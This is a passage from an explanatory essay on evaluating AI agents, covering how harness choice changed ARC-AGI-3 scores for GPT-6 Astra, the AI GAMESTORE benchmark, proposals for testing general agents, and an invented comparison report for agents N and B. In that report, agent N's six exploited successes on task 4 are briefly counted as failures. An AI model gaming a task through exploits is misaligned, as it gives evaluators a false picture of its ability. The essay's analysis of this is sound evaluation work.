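OpenAI was puzzled by the low score and looked for the cause in the harness, the software that gives a model its memory, tools and instructions during a test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and the brief notes it had left, but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it.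 Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply, which was that standard conditions without any provider's special settings keep the comparison fair. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness adds the provider's own handling of reasoning and long conversations. The results on the semi-private games, with total costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

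| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning under the adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness. Oddly, low effort did worse than no extra reasoning under the Standard harness. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes that the Standard harness preserves, but ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

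Much of the public discussion ignored the difference between harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and the outlet admits that its own launch coverage repeated it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The better harness therefore accounts for 37 points of the reported gap, and the other 55 points are progress made in about two months.

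ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. OpenAI argues that the adapter is closer to how people use its models, and for a customer choosing a product, OpenAI is right. The shared interface also isn't neutral, because it puts a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning at a greater disadvantage than one that writes everything down. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which is more useful than publishing either alone.

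A general-purpose adapter also differs from a harness built for particular games. Researchers at Duke University developed such a harness around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one public game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The official results exclude such harnesses because their designers supply part of the intelligence.

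People disagree about how general Astra is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who suggested at the launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and reports that, with the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but models that understood a game's mechanics generally played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI because every game has fixed rules, a definite goal and a narrow format, unlike most of the world.

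The two scores also differ in how well they show whether an agent performs evenly across games. A mean of 62.7% could come from full marks on about 34 of the 55 games and almost nothing on the others, or from moderate results on all of them. With a mean of 99.9%, no game's score can be below about 94%, even if the entire shortfall fell in that game. A capped average close to its ceiling therefore establishes that an agent is competent across the tested games, but not that it is competent at other kinds of task.

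By late November 2026 the benchmark had stopped separating the leading models. ARC Prize lists these results, among others:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

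Inkling 2 Small is within two points of the leaders on the original puzzles and about 95 points behind them on the games. The average of its three results, 60%, isn't close to any of them. But the list doesn't show which harness produced each score. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%, which matches its adapter run, so some of the gap between the top and bottom rows may come from the harness. These figures also can't be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

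### Games that people already play

All the ARC-AGI-3 games come from one studio with one set of design rules, so they lack the independence of the Atari games, which came from many companies. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) seeks that independence on a larger scale. It proposes measuring general intelligence by how well a system learns to play any game that people might design for other people, compared with human players given the same time. Games that people are likely to create and pass on would count for more. This weighting differs from that of Legg and Hutter, whose sum consists mostly of environments that nobody would ever build or enjoy.

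The first version samples from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. The researchers started with 7,500 games, kept the popular ones with high ratings, and had a language model select those that a person could play within minutes and a short program could reproduce. Another language model wrote a simplified version of each, and human testers asked for corrections until it worked properly. This took about half an hour per game, so the researchers can replace games that developers have started to train on. They made 100 games and keep 90% of them private.

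In this test, 106 people and seven models played the games, with each model playing every game three times. Each player had two minutes per game. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the software paused the game every second to get the model's moves for the next second. Each model also received a description of the game and could keep notes, so this test requires less discovery than ARC-AGI-3.

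The researchers set the median human score on each game at 100, limited model scores to between 1 and 10,000, and took the geometric mean across games. The best model reached 8.5. The top six, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly. On 30 to 40% of the games, models got less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they got 10 to 30%, and on a few easy ones they beat it. They did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. All seven models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap with humans has probably narrowed.

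The geometric mean penalises failure more than ARC-AGI-3's average does. If N's and B's scores were treated as percentages of the human median, their geometric means would be 32 and 70. But the floor has a large effect, as it did on GPT-5's coherence score. Suppose a model scores 20 on 65 games and less than 0.1 on the other 35. Its geometric mean is 7.0 with the floor at 1, and 3.1 with the floor at 0.1. A high score on one game can also still offset a low score on another. Scores of 10,000 and 1 on two games have a geometric mean of 100, the same as matching the median human on both.

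Sampling from real games gives the tester less choice over tasks. The filters restore some of that choice because they favour short, casual games that a language model can program, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that these cover only a small part of the games people play. Weighting games by popularity is also debatable. Popularity reflects what people enjoy on a phone, which is a better guide to human interests than program length but may have little to do with the work someone wants an agent to do.

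### The same agent in every environment

Neither benchmark tests whether an agent that plays games can also answer customers or repair software. Separate benchmarks exist for such jobs, but developers usually adapt an agent to each one. *Ready For General Agents?*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that testing adapted agents doesn't measure the central property of a general agent, which is how well it works in an unfamiliar environment without special preparation.

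Much of the difficulty in testing one agent on several benchmarks comes from incompatible interfaces. τ-bench requires an agent to exchange messages with a customer, WebArena requires clicks and scrolling, and TerminalBench requires typed commands. An agent built for one can't run on another until someone writes code to connect them, and that code may include hints that help the agent. Some test frameworks solve this by making every agent use the same interface, such as a browser or a command line, but this can handicap an agent designed for a different one.

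The proposal is to add a layer between agents and environments. Each environment would describe its task, the available information and the permitted actions in a standard form, without advice on strategy. Each agent would connect in its own way. Testers would keep the record of every run and report success, cost, robustness and how efficiently the agent discovered what it needed.

Such a framework, which nobody has fully built yet, would prevent a developer from entering a different specialist for every benchmark, as LeCun said happened with Llama 4. It wouldn't settle how to weight the environments or combine their results, so an agent like N could still win if someone averaged the results. It would also face the same trade-off as ARC Prize, since a score from an agent's preferred interface measures the agent and the interface together. Under the proposal, testers would separate these effects,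 which would mean running the same model with several kinds of agent software and the same software with several models.

The post supports its case for general agents with two comparisons, which show why this separation matters. On a set of scientific research tasks, a simple general agent scored 44% at $0.31 per task, and a much larger specialised system scored 53% at $3.40. However, the simple agent ran on GPT-5 and the specialised one on several older models, so the simple agent's result may owe more to its model than to its design. The second comparison is better controlled because both agents used Claude 4 Sonnet. On a set of software repairs, a small general agent solved 65% at $0.37 each, and a specialised one solved 67% at about $2.50.

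Some researchers would replace a continuous score with grades. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates performance separately from generality. A system is Competent if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult and Expert if it reaches the 90th percentile, and each grade has a narrow and a general version. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel later described agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Either scheme prevents great skill in one field from being mistaken for generality. But Morris and colleagues require a given level on only most tasks. If a score of 100 corresponds to Expert and 70 to Competent, N is Expert on three tasks out of four and B is only Competent on all of them, so N gets the higher grade. Someone also has to decide which tasks to include.

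### A report on N and B

A better report can fix some problems that a better benchmark leaves. Suppose testers give N and B 50 different items from each of the four tasks, and 50 from each of two further tasks that neither developer knew about. All the numbers below are invented. Scores are percentages of items completed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | N | B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100 (93–100) | 70 (56–81) |
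| Task 2 | 100 (93–100) | 70 (56–81) |
| Task 3 | 100 (93–100) | 70 (56–81) |
| Task 4 | 0 (0–7) | 70 (56–81) |
| Unseen task 5 | 84 (71–92) | 58 (44–71) |
| Unseen task 6 | 4 (1–13) | 52 (39–65) |
| Successes disallowed as exploits | 6, all on task 4 | 0 |
| Runs repeated after a server fault | 0 | 2 |
| Mean of tasks 1–4, common harness | 75 | 70 |
| Mean of tasks 1–4, developer's own harness | 76 | 81 |
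| Cost per run | $0.40 | $1.10 |

N's lead of 5 points on the mean is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, but the difference on task 4, which the mean obscures, is far too large to be chance. The intervals account only for chance variation in the items, not for the choice of tasks. N's results on the two unseen tasks are 80 points apart, so nobody could predict how it would do on a seventh task. B's results are closer together, which is some evidence, though from only two tasks, that it copes with unfamiliar work.

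Invalid runs need separate entries because they have different causes. The testers repeat a run after a server fault, since the agent didn't cause it. They count an exploit as a failure because the agent is responsible, but they still report it. If they had counted N's six exploits as successes, its score on task 4 would have been 12 and its mean 78. Readers who would treat such runs differently can recalculate, as they could with METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

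Missing runs are harder to correct for. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had been used. If Fable averaged 60 on those 113 (an invented figure), scoring the nine as failures would lower its average to 55.6, and scoring them as full successes would raise it to 63.0. Astra's lead could then be anywhere from 2.5 to 9.9 points.

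The agents rank in opposite orders in the two harness rows, so anyone who claims that one is better has to specify the harness. The better choice also depends on cost. On the four main tasks, N costs $0.53 per completed item and B costs $1.57, so N is better value for anyone who doesn't need task 4. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots every score against cost. If the testers have rated what each item demands, they can add a capability profile. They can also add a row for an agent that does nothing, which would reveal tasks that can be passed without any action.

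The report can then give a summary number, the rule used to compute it, and the decision it is meant to inform. The help desk that can hand task 4 to its staff would use its weighted mean, which favours N. Another company might want an agent to work unattended overnight on jobs that each involve all four tasks. If failures on different tasks are independent, the chance of finishing a job is the product of the four success rates, which is 0% for N and 0.7⁴, or 24%, for B. B is the better of the two, but the company should probably use neither, even though B's mean is 70.

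### Readers will rank the agents anyway

Few people read an eleven-row table. Journalists looking for a headline and buyers making a shortlist will take whichever number is easiest to find, and more detail in a report doesn't stop them from misreading it. The reception of Astra's results supports this objection. ARC Prize published both scores with labels and an explanation, but the comparison that spread still mixed scores from the two harnesses.

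Leaving out a summary number would probably make things worse, because readers would average the rows themselves, weighting them equally without thought. A publisher has more influence by choosing the number people will repeat and attaching its conditions, as in "62.7% on the Standard harness", which is short enough for a headline. A leaderboard can rank results from different harnesses separately and show N and B as tied on the mean until there is enough data to distinguish them. It can also show the lowest task score beside the average, so that anyone who copies the 75 also sees the 0.

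Rankings also affect people who never read the report, because developers train agents to do well on whatever measure the leaderboard sorts by. The publisher chooses the default order, though it can't control which column a newspaper quotes. It can also release every agent's result on every item, so that the help desk and the overnight company can each sort the agents by their own rule.
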